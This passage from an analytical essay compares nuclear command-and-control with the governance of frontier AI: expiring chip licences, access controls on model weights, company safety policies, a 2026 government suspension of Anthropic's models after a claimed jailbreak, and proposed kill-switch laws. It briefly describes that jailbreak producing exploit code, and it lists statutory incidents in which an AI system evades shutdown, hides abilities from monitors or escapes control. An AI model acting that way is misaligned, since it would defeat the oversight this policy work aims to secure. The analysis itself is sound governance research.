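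Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That tradeoff makes sense for equipment that can change or expose a whole network. An emergency stop switch for an AI model could have lighter protection, because someone who misuses it can interrupt the service but can't steal the model or give it new instructions.

### What an AI company can borrow

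An AI company can easily copy the format of an emergency message. A stop order could identify the model, a shutdown plan that staff have already tested, a start time, an expiry time and a serial number, followed by the signatures. A 64-byte signature written as letters and digits is 128 characters long, shorter than a typical nuclear message. Someone could read it over the telephone if every computer network were down.

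The company also needs a channel that doesn't depend on its normal network, login system or name servers. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes CATALINK, a proposed hotline for leaders in a nuclear crisis that would aim for "radical simplicity" by using as few components as possible. The company could do the same with satellite phones, a printed contact list and a switch inside the data centre. It should trace each route all the way to the machines, since two telephone providers may use the same cable.

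Regular drills would show whether the routes work. Department of Defense staff visiting a missile control centre had been inside for only 15 seconds when an emergency message arrived and the crew sent them out. An AI company could send exercise orders at equally inconvenient times and record how long each one takes to carry out. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of orders would succeed, it would need 299 successes in a row, assuming independent tests under the same conditions. That would take almost six years of weekly tests or about ten months of daily automated ones.

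Automated tests don't show whether an engineer will answer the phone, so the company also needs drills with people. It should hold some drills with the main network and login system switched off, because hundreds of successful tests on a normal day would be weak evidence that an order would get through during an outage like Facebook's.

Radiation-hardened satellites and electronics are mostly unnecessary for AI. Nuclear commanders need them because an order to retaliate may have to travel after an attack has begun. An attack that destroyed an AI data centre would also stop the models running there. To stop copies elsewhere, a working telephone and someone with access to the off switch would be more useful than equipment that can survive a nuclear explosion.

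## What happens when no order arrives

Even a good communications system can fail, so designers must decide in advance what people and machines should do when no order arrives. A fail-safe default is the harmless state a system enters when it loses orders, power or communications. For a nuclear weapon, that would seem to mean staying unfired, and American bomber crews worked under such a rule. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also made plans to retaliate after an attack had killed their leaders or cut them off.

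### Bombers that turned back

In the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command wanted its bombers in the air before Soviet missiles could destroy them on the ground, but it couldn't be sure a warning was real. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes the Air Force's 1958 solution, a procedure called "Fail Safe". Crews would take off, fly to a set point on their route and return to base unless they received a "go" word. In tests over the previous few months, the word had reached 95% of the aircraft.

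A lost message would be far more dangerous if crews had to attack unless someone recalled them. Suppose 100 bombers take off and five of them receive nothing. Under Fail Safe, if the war is real, 95 bombers attack and those five go home. Under the opposite rule, a false alarm would end with 95 bombers turning back and five dropping nuclear bombs.

The safe default also made the Air Force more willing to launch. Its chief of staff argued that bombers could take off on a doubtful warning "without the slightest risk", whereas nobody could recall missiles. He told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that he had already instructed Strategic Air Command to launch its alert bombers automatically in a defence emergency. This looks like the overcompensation that Sagan warned about.

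The system carried some risk. Burr (2010), in *The Air Force versus Hollywood*, points out that an Air Force film about it glossed over the extent to which bomber crews could use their weapons on their own. The Air Force also kept some armed bombers in the air at all times under the same rule, and crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 spilled radioactive debris.

### Retaliation without a president

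A rule like Fail Safe would let an enemy prevent retaliation by killing the president. Dwight Eisenhower addressed this through predelegation, giving senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. He approved general guidelines in 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, explains that the instructions covered attacks on the United States or on major American forces abroad, including some attacks with conventional weapons. The permission lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor.

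The limits were stricter where a mistake could start an all-out war. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that gets secret documents declassified, commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets, such as incoming bombers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. Otherwise, they had to "make every effort" to reach him first. If Soviet forces attacked Americans overseas, a commander who couldn't reach the president could strike those forces but not Soviet territory.

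The instructions in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required both a complete loss of contact with the Joint Chiefs and confirmation that a nuclear attack on the United States had really happened before the commander could act without an order. The text describing what he could then do is still blacked out. The Atlantic commander had to warn retaliating aircrews that they might receive a recall order on the way.

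The second condition could easily be met by accident. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Washington lost contact with the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii for part of every day. The admiral there had also passed his authority down to officers who often lost contact with him, although Eisenhower had wanted no further delegation without his specific approval.

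Instructions written in advance may also fit the actual attack badly. Until October 1968, a plan called Furtherance authorised a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack left the president dead or missing, even if that attack was conventional and came from another country. Lyndon Johnson replaced this with a limited response against the appropriate country. Predelegation was also hard to undo completely. Bruce Blair wrote that Bill Clinton's administration quietly rolled it back around 1993 but left the codes with the military, so commanders kept some ability to order a launch after losing the authority to do so.

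### Letters from the prime minister

Soon after taking office, each British prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack kills the prime minister. The letter may tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join an ally's forces or to use their own judgement. Only the prime minister knows which option the letters contain, and they are destroyed unread when a new prime minister takes over.

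Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that a commander may open the letter only after a long and complex series of checks. In 1983, four hours without any naval communications from Britain was enough to begin the process. The checks now reportedly include whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. Commanders have time for these checks because the missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire.

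When no order arrives, a British commander therefore follows a letter in which an elected leader has already decided what to do, and that decision may be to do nothing. An enemy can't know what the letters contain, so they deter an attack even if they don't order retaliation. A letter ordering retaliation would be useless if British crews needed a code from outside the submarine to fire, as American crews do.

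### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a backup command system called Perimeter, often known in the West as "Dead Hand". It is meant to deliver a launch order after an attack has destroyed the normal command system. It reportedly launches special missiles that broadcast the order in flight to the surviving weapons. Perimeter entered service in 1986, according to the Russian Defence Ministry (cited in Ryabikhin, 2019, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*). The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty.

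Accounts differ on whether Perimeter can start this process without a human decision. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said in a 1993 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. His superiors approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it and it "was never realized". According to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), the Soviet general Andrian Danilevich also said that work on automatic systems had stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But several other officials told the same interviewers that the trigger was deployed, to be switched on only in a crisis.

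Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, described a partly automatic system. In his account, retold in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, officials first had to turn it on. It then monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion and, if it found any, tried to contact the leadership. It moved towards retaliation only if that failed, and even then it wasn't fully automatic. This might explain why the witnesses disagree, since a system with automatic sensors and a human operator could look automatic to some of the people who worked on it and manual to others.

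A guaranteed response can make a crisis safer as well as more dangerous. Surikov said Soviet planners leaned towards striking first because they doubted their forces could survive an attack and respond. A leader who trusts the backup can wait to find out whether a warning is real. But RAND treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war, although it assumes a degree of automation that the witnesses dispute.

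Nuclear command is therefore only partly fail-safe, and the defaults could differ even within one country. Burr and Savranskaya note that Soviet troops about to lose a nuclear weapons site were supposed to destroy the weapons rather than use them, although Perimeter existed to make sure other weapons would fire.

### Whether AI needs a guaranteed response

States plan for retaliation after their leaders' deaths because an enemy who expects no response has less reason not to attack. Most decisions about AI don't involve this threat. If the people who approve a training run can't be reached, the run can wait, and nobody would gain much by silencing them.

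The closest parallel is a model that defends computer networks. If it stops whenever its approvers stop responding, an attacker has a reason to cut them off first, much as a nuclear enemy might target the president. The model needs to keep working during an attack, but it can do so without counterattacking automatically or having permission to train a stronger model.

### Chip licences that expire

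Like a bomber that turns back unless it receives an order to proceed, an AI chip with an expiring licence stops unless a new message arrives. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an "off" signal wouldn't be enough, because there is no reliable way to send one to stolen chips that are hidden, shielded and offline.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that might be added to existing chips through a software update. The licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a serial number and a permitted number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the file is meant for it and rejects any serial number that isn't higher than the last one used. It then counts down the permitted cycles as it runs, and at zero it halts and checks for a new licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵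 cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

Petrie would not let chip makers decide who gets a licence, because they might fear bad publicity if they refused one. He suggests that several regulators could sign each licence, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) would give the decision to a national regulator or a treaty body, which could use it as a "pause button". A country's chips could also depend on another country's continuing signature. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) calls this "akin to distributing a veto".

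In the 2024 version, an owner could save up licences and keep working after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie's later design prevents this with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, each of which generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. But the chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, so after a blackout a data centre couldn't restart until the signer issued new licences, even if it had renewed every licence that morning. If the blackout had also disabled the signer, engineers would face a problem like Facebook's in 2021, when the tools for repairing its network relied on that network to work.

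Petrie's chips stop working entirely on expiry. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions a milder option, in which the chip keeps running at reduced capacity. This would make an outage less disruptive, but a thief could keep using a stolen chip at that capacity indefinitely.

None of this is ready to withstand a determined government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the software version as very unlikely to be secure against states. A stronger version needs built-in metering, which still requires research, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough.

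### How long a licence should last

A 30-day licence leaves a stolen chip usable for up to 30 days. A one-day licence cuts that to a day, but it also stops every honest user once the signer has been offline for a day.

Suppose there are 100,000 lawful chips, thieves take another 500 during the year, and the signer goes down once, for three days. Each chip renews its licence so often that the licence is nearly full when contact ends. A chip-day is one chip working for one day.

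| Licence length | Chip-days available to thieves | Lawful chip-days lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 | 200,000 |
| 3 days | 1,500 | 0 |
| 7 days | 3,500 | 0 |
| 30 days | 15,000 | 0 |

Extending the licence from one day to three gives thieves 1,000 more chip-days and saves lawful users 200,000. The one-day licence is better only if a stolen chip-day does more than 200 times as much harm as a lost lawful one. Beyond three days, a longer licence helps lawful users only if an outage lasts longer than expected, so a week might be reasonable.

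A week of stolen use on 500 chips would not be enough to train a frontier model, but it could be plenty of time to misuse a stolen model. If a regulator wanted to halt everyone by no longer renewing seven-day licences, some chips would likewise keep running for a week. That is far too slow if an AI agent is attacking other companies' computers, so the regulator would also need a direct stop order, with expiry as a backup.

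The trade-off is hard to escape because lost contact could mean either that a chip has been stolen or that the signer is offline. Predelegation required evidence of an attack as well as silence, which suggests a partial solution. A chip that lost contact could run for a month, but halt within a day if it also failed a location check or detected that someone had opened its enclosure. An owner could still break the rules without moving the chips, so a regulator would still need inspections.

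### When switching off does harm

Fail-safe rules assume that stopping is harmless. Stopping a training run or a planned release is mostly harmless, although it may cost money and delay useful services.

Stopping a model that is already in use can disrupt the work that depends on it. A hospital that uses one to check prescriptions could go back to manual checks for an hour, but perhaps not for a month if it had cut the staff who used to do them. An agent halted halfway through moving patient records might leave them split between two systems. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that companies can lose a model suddenly, so they need a tested way to work without it and safe points at which agents can stop.

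Defenders may lose their model while attackers keep theirs, because a licence does nothing to a stolen model running on unlicensed chips. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a day, and defenders stop 98% of them with a model's help and 90% without it. A three-day halt would let through 240 more break-ins. Halting the model would still be right if the model were likely to do more damage than those break-ins, but a halt caused by a broken licence server would bring no benefit.

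Countries face a similar problem when their rivals don't stop. If one country's chips need a foreign signature and another's don't, the first country risks falling behind whenever the signer refuses. Ansari warns that remote disablement can give one party geopolitical leverage. Two countries could reduce this imbalance by each requiring the other's signature, since if one refused, the other would probably refuse in return. But the country with more unlicensed chips would still have an advantage, and both would have a reason to hide some.

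### Different defaults for starting and stopping

These cases support separate defaults for start authority and stop authority. Start authority should fail closed, so that nothing new begins without the required approvals. If three of five approvers are unreachable, a company shouldn't lower the threshold to release a model on time. Stop authority should survive the loss of most of its holders, since an emergency may be the reason they are missing. The Air Force applied the same principle in its squadrons, where the last working control centre normally had only the code to inhibit a launch.

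An expiring licence stops the chips when nobody renews it, even if every key holder is gone. This is useful if the chips have been stolen, but dangerous if a hospital depends on them. Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed all the signing keys would disable the chips permanently, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

Essential services could also have a form of predelegation. A deputy regulator could renew their licences if the main signer disappeared, but could not approve new training runs, and would lose this power as soon as the main signer returned. With Petrie's 2024 design, the signer could leave licences in a safe, like the prime minister's letters, because the chip checks only a serial number. His later design would require a spare key, since nobody can sign a licence for a random number that the chip hasn't generated yet, and the theft of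 that key would be much worse than the theft of a few licences.

The main objection to making a model easy to stop is that saboteurs could exploit this. A criminal who can threaten or bribe one holder could shut down a hospital's model and demand money to restore it. A hostile state could shut down a model that defends networks just before attacking them. Petrie lists blocking legitimate use among the abuses that his design must prevent.

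Limiting one person's authority to a short pause limits the damage, but an attacker could coerce that person into ordering one pause after another. A company could require a second person's agreement for any repeat within the same week. It could also prepare an older, well-tested model to take over essential work when the newest one stops. The older model would need separate licences and a separate login system, or the same attack could take down both. With a replacement ready, staff would have less reason to hesitate over a justified stop, and an extortionist would have less to threaten them with.

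## Who can approve, restrict or stop a frontier model

In December 2026 no American law required several parties to agree before a company released a frontier model. AI companies made that decision under their own rules, although the federal government had shown in June that it could overrule a company within hours. The questions for each arrangement are who has to agree, who can block a model alone and who checks the person at the top.

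### Two people to open the weights

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its controls on access to model weights in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. Without an expiry date, permissions tend to pile up until many people can open a file they no longer need.

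This makes it harder for an outsider who has taken over one employee's account to reach the weights. Anthropic promised much less protection against its own staff. In May 2025, the month it published this description, it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards against catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, the policy had until then explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats its security had to withstand. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

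A "sophisticated" insider here meant any employee who had standing access to the systems that process weights or could request temporary access, so the term included everyone who could file a request under the two-person rule. The rule still hindered these insiders, but Anthropic did not claim that its security as a whole would stop them. The US Air Force, by contrast, is strictest with people who already know how to launch a missile.

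Some changes to the software around the weights also need extra reviewers. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. That saves time, but Claude would be a poor second approver for changes to the systems that protect its own weights, because a flaw in the model could also affect its review.

### A policy that treats the chief executive as a threat

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's security must now protect against insiders, and that the policy recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. American nuclear safeguards, by contrast, protect against everyone except the president.

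Anthropic (2026) explained that the new policy separates what the company promises to do regardless of its rivals from what it only recommends for the whole industry. One reason was that a single company may be unable to reach the highest level of security, which RAND, whose scale the policy uses, describes as "currently not possible". But guarding against a chief executive is partly an organisational problem, because it depends on who runs the access system and whom that person answers to.

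The policy bases decisions about models on Risk Reports, which Anthropic is to publish every three to six months. According to Zvi, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the policy, normally decide. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to that from competitors' existing models. The Trust is an independent body, designed so that its trustees have no financial interest in the company and eventually choose most of the board. Extra approval makes sense for arguments from marginal risk because a company under commercial pressure can easily persuade itself that its rivals are just as dangerous.

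In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, required its approval for the company's choice of reviewers, and granted it regular briefings. These changes make the Trust less dependent on management's account, but they don't let it stop a release.

Zvi mainly objects that a model doesn't have to pass any gate before release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can go ahead whatever the report contains, unless one of the other vetoes applies. He would require the board and the Trust, as well as these two officers, to approve any substantial increase in capabilities. This would cause some delays, but releases can be postponed.

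He also objects that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fourth revision in less than five months. One revision clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. Zvi replies that the new policy dropped the provisions for ensuring that Anthropic would be physically able to pause. Nuclear command involves the same distinction between the authority to act and the ability to do so.

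In February, Anthropic expanded the channels employees can use to report violations of the policy, and it forbids retaliation against those who do. This improves on the nuclear command chain, where an officer who doubts a launch order can only obey or refuse. However, a report may not stop a violation in time.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023. All three were voluntary at first, so a company's leaders could set the conditions for a release and then decide whether the company had met them.

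### A voluntary preview for the government

President Donald Trump set up a form of outside review by executive order on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", those whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials and using a classified test.

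A participating developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

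On paper, nobody in government has a veto. The order rules out using it to create any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The director classifies a model, and the developer decides whether to release it. The threshold is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it evenly. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

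### Ten days later

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners that used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export control law to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The letter cited technologies "essential to the national security of the United States" but gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

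The directive covered only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone worldwide because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A stop order can only be as narrow as the recipient's controls allow, so officials who want a narrow one need to know in advance what the company can switch off separately. In this case, blocking certain requests about software flaws might have been enough.

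According to an Axios report quoted by 9to5Mac, an administration official said the Commerce Department had acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had gotten the model to ignore its safeguards. Axios also reported that the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop the release.

The other company was Amazon. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested eight other models to see whether this was unusual. All eight could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

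If those results are right, the shutdown took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it reports that government researchers also tested Fable's safeguards and found them extremely strong. The officials who stopped the model on 12 June did not yet have the results of the next two weeks' work, so their decision may have been reasonable that evening but harder to defend a week later.

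### How access came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The government restored access in stages. A letter of 26 June cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, which had been in place for 18 days according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable the next day.

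The department lifted the export controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic's own list includes giving government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, notifying officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, and setting aside computing power for government research. Anthropic was already doing some of this work. Early access was supposed to be voluntary, but every other developer could now see what the government could do to a company that released a model against its wishes.

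The dispute also showed that there is no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily someone could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. A published scale would help an official decide whether to block one kind of request or shut down a whole model, and make the decision easier to challenge afterwards.

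### OpenAI waits for approval

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June. The government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and it agreed. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government who was taking part. It added that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

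The government seems to have done more than receive a list. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reports that officials had to approve customers case by case. Two White House offices had raised concerns, and the administration believed that a slower release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models.

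OpenAI's own safety rules did not require this limit. The company judged that Sol, the strongest of the models, fell below the "Critical" level for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

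On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch. OpenAI had waited 12 days for this permission, although no statute required it and the executive order disclaimed any such requirement.

### One president's veto, and the case for acting fast

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. In it, Adam Conner warns that a president with sole control over releases could secretly abuse that power. The administration might name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had perhaps invested.

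Conner offers these cases as hypotheticals, but he thinks the administration's record makes them plausible. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so outsiders can't easily tell whether the June directive was a security measure, a punishment or some of both.

There is also a serious security case for acting. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model. If somebody had found a way to get that full ability out of Fable, attackers could have used every extra hour online to find flaws, and they would have kept what they learned even after the model was shut down. An official who can't yet tell a minor bypass from a serious one has good reason to stop the model first and investigate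 afterwards.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic similarly says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power here but no coherent rules for when to use it.

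The security case is stronger for the June episode than for GPT-5.6. In June, a possible bypass of a public model needed an answer within hours, which is roughly the reasoning behind giving a president sole authority to order a nuclear launch. GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so officials could have consulted a second body, published their criteria or given written reasons without increasing the danger. Even in June, the urgency lasted days at most. The need to stop a model quickly does not require the same department to decide, with no deadline, when it may start again.

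### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would put some emergency powers into law. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). Lieu also co-sponsors the bill that would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. He would have many people share the decision to start a nuclear war but let one official stop an AI model, which fits the different risks of starting and stopping.

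The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order anything from the suspension of a single account to the shutdown of a whole AI system. The order would have to be proportionate. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company running them earns at least $500 million a year from them. The secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. There are four kinds:

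- somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down;
- the system escapes control, for instance by pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

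The second kind sets a high bar, but the last requires no harm at all. Software agents often misunderstand what people want, so a secretary who read the clause broadly could count many ordinary mistakes as incidents. But Amazon's jailbreak probably wouldn't have counted, because researchers produced it in testing and the model wasn't escaping anyone's control. The bill would leave export controls untouched, so the Commerce Department could still do what it did in June.

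A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Government inspectors would then check that it had, and the secretary would report to Congress. Keeping the weights makes a mistaken shutdown reversible, but the dangerous model still exists, so whoever guards the stored copy needs a two-person rule as much as before.

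The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours might therefore wait a week and get no reply. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, so a company might lose its customers before the court ruled in its favor.

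Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from the model, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. The larger company might make more by ignoring the order than by obeying it, though the attorney general could still ask a court to step in. A penalty that rose with revenue would put similar pressure on both companies.

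A safer rule would let the secretary order a shutdown alone, but the order would lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge or a second agency agreed to extend it. The secretary could act just as fast, but would no longer be the only one who could quickly correct a mistaken shutdown.

### Approval before release

Other proposals cover releases as well as emergencies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three bills that members of Congress had proposed by early December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

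Anthropic had been circulating its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

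| Proposal | Who could block or stop a model | Distinctive condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | An incident must already have happened; a court can review the order afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The federal government | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The federal government | An advanced model needs approval before release |
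| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The federal government | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; officials can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, if the government persuades it | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk |

The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft have opposite defaults. The MONITOR Act keeps a model unreleased until the government approves it, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to win in court to keep a model off the market. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay every release under the MONITOR Act and stop none under Anthropic's draft. Release is often irreversible, especially when a company publishes the weights, and this is a reason to prefer the MONITOR Act's default for the most dangerous models. But that default would also give whoever controls the regulator the power that worries Conner.

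Anthropic's draft protects better against that abuse, because a judge is neither a rival of the company nor a subordinate of the president. Its weakness is the standard of proof. Blocking a model is most useful before anyone has misused it, when the government may have worrying test results but no sign of an imminent catastrophe. In explaining its February rewrite, Anthropic said its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. A government with only that evidence would probably lose in court. A court could instead ask whether the evidence was serious enough to justify a short delay for more testing.

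The SAFE AI Act would address a different weakness, which is that approvers see only what the company shows them. Evaluators who work inside a company can watch tests as they happen, but they may come to identify with its staff, so an agency would need to rotate them. Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

### Beyond the United States

The European Union already has the statutory powers that American lawmakers are debating. RUSI points out that the EU's AI Act gives its AI Office a published legal basis to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and bring in independent experts. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to restrict these models' access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access,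 and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can therefore block a model in Europe without American agreement, but it can't stop the model from running in an American data centre.

This limit is a bigger problem for smaller countries. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the argument that Britain would remain exposed to superintelligent systems built in the United States. That is a fair point about dangers that begin abroad, but a weaker reason to have no switch at all, because a national order could still cut off a harmful model running in British data centres or serving British hospitals.

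Some international proposals would give several countries a say, for example through expiring chip licences that a treaty body or a foreign government would have to renew. Such ideas may find more support after the June 2026 directive, which showed America's allies that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight through a decision in which they had no part. RUSI expects some of them to respond by building their own models or relying on ones with published weights, which would leave more models that no single switch could turn off.

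### Who pulls the trigger, and what it shuts off

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The June directive supports their objection on all three points. One cabinet secretary used a power that Congress had not designed for the purpose, the order shut off far more than it named, and nobody had published a standard for using that power.

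The AI Kill Switch Act does better on the first point because it names the official, but it only partly addresses the others. The incidents it lists range from ten deaths to a misunderstood goal. It also relies on the company running the model being able to switch it off, but an order to that company would not stop copies on someone else's computers.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control and the company didn't act, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly, and that they would realistically have to go through the courts. Investigators might first have to work out which data centre the system was in. Even if a utility disconnected the right building, on-site backup power might keep the system running, as it did for data centres that lost their connection to the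 grid in two recent events.

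## How nuclear chains have been compromised

A chain of command is compromised when someone without authority to give orders controls or misleads one of its people, keys, devices, channels or sources of information. Spies and coup plotters have done this to nuclear forces. More often, faulty computers or careless staff have caused failures that an attacker would want to cause. Those accidents are included here because they tested the same safeguards.

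### False attacks on NORAD's screens

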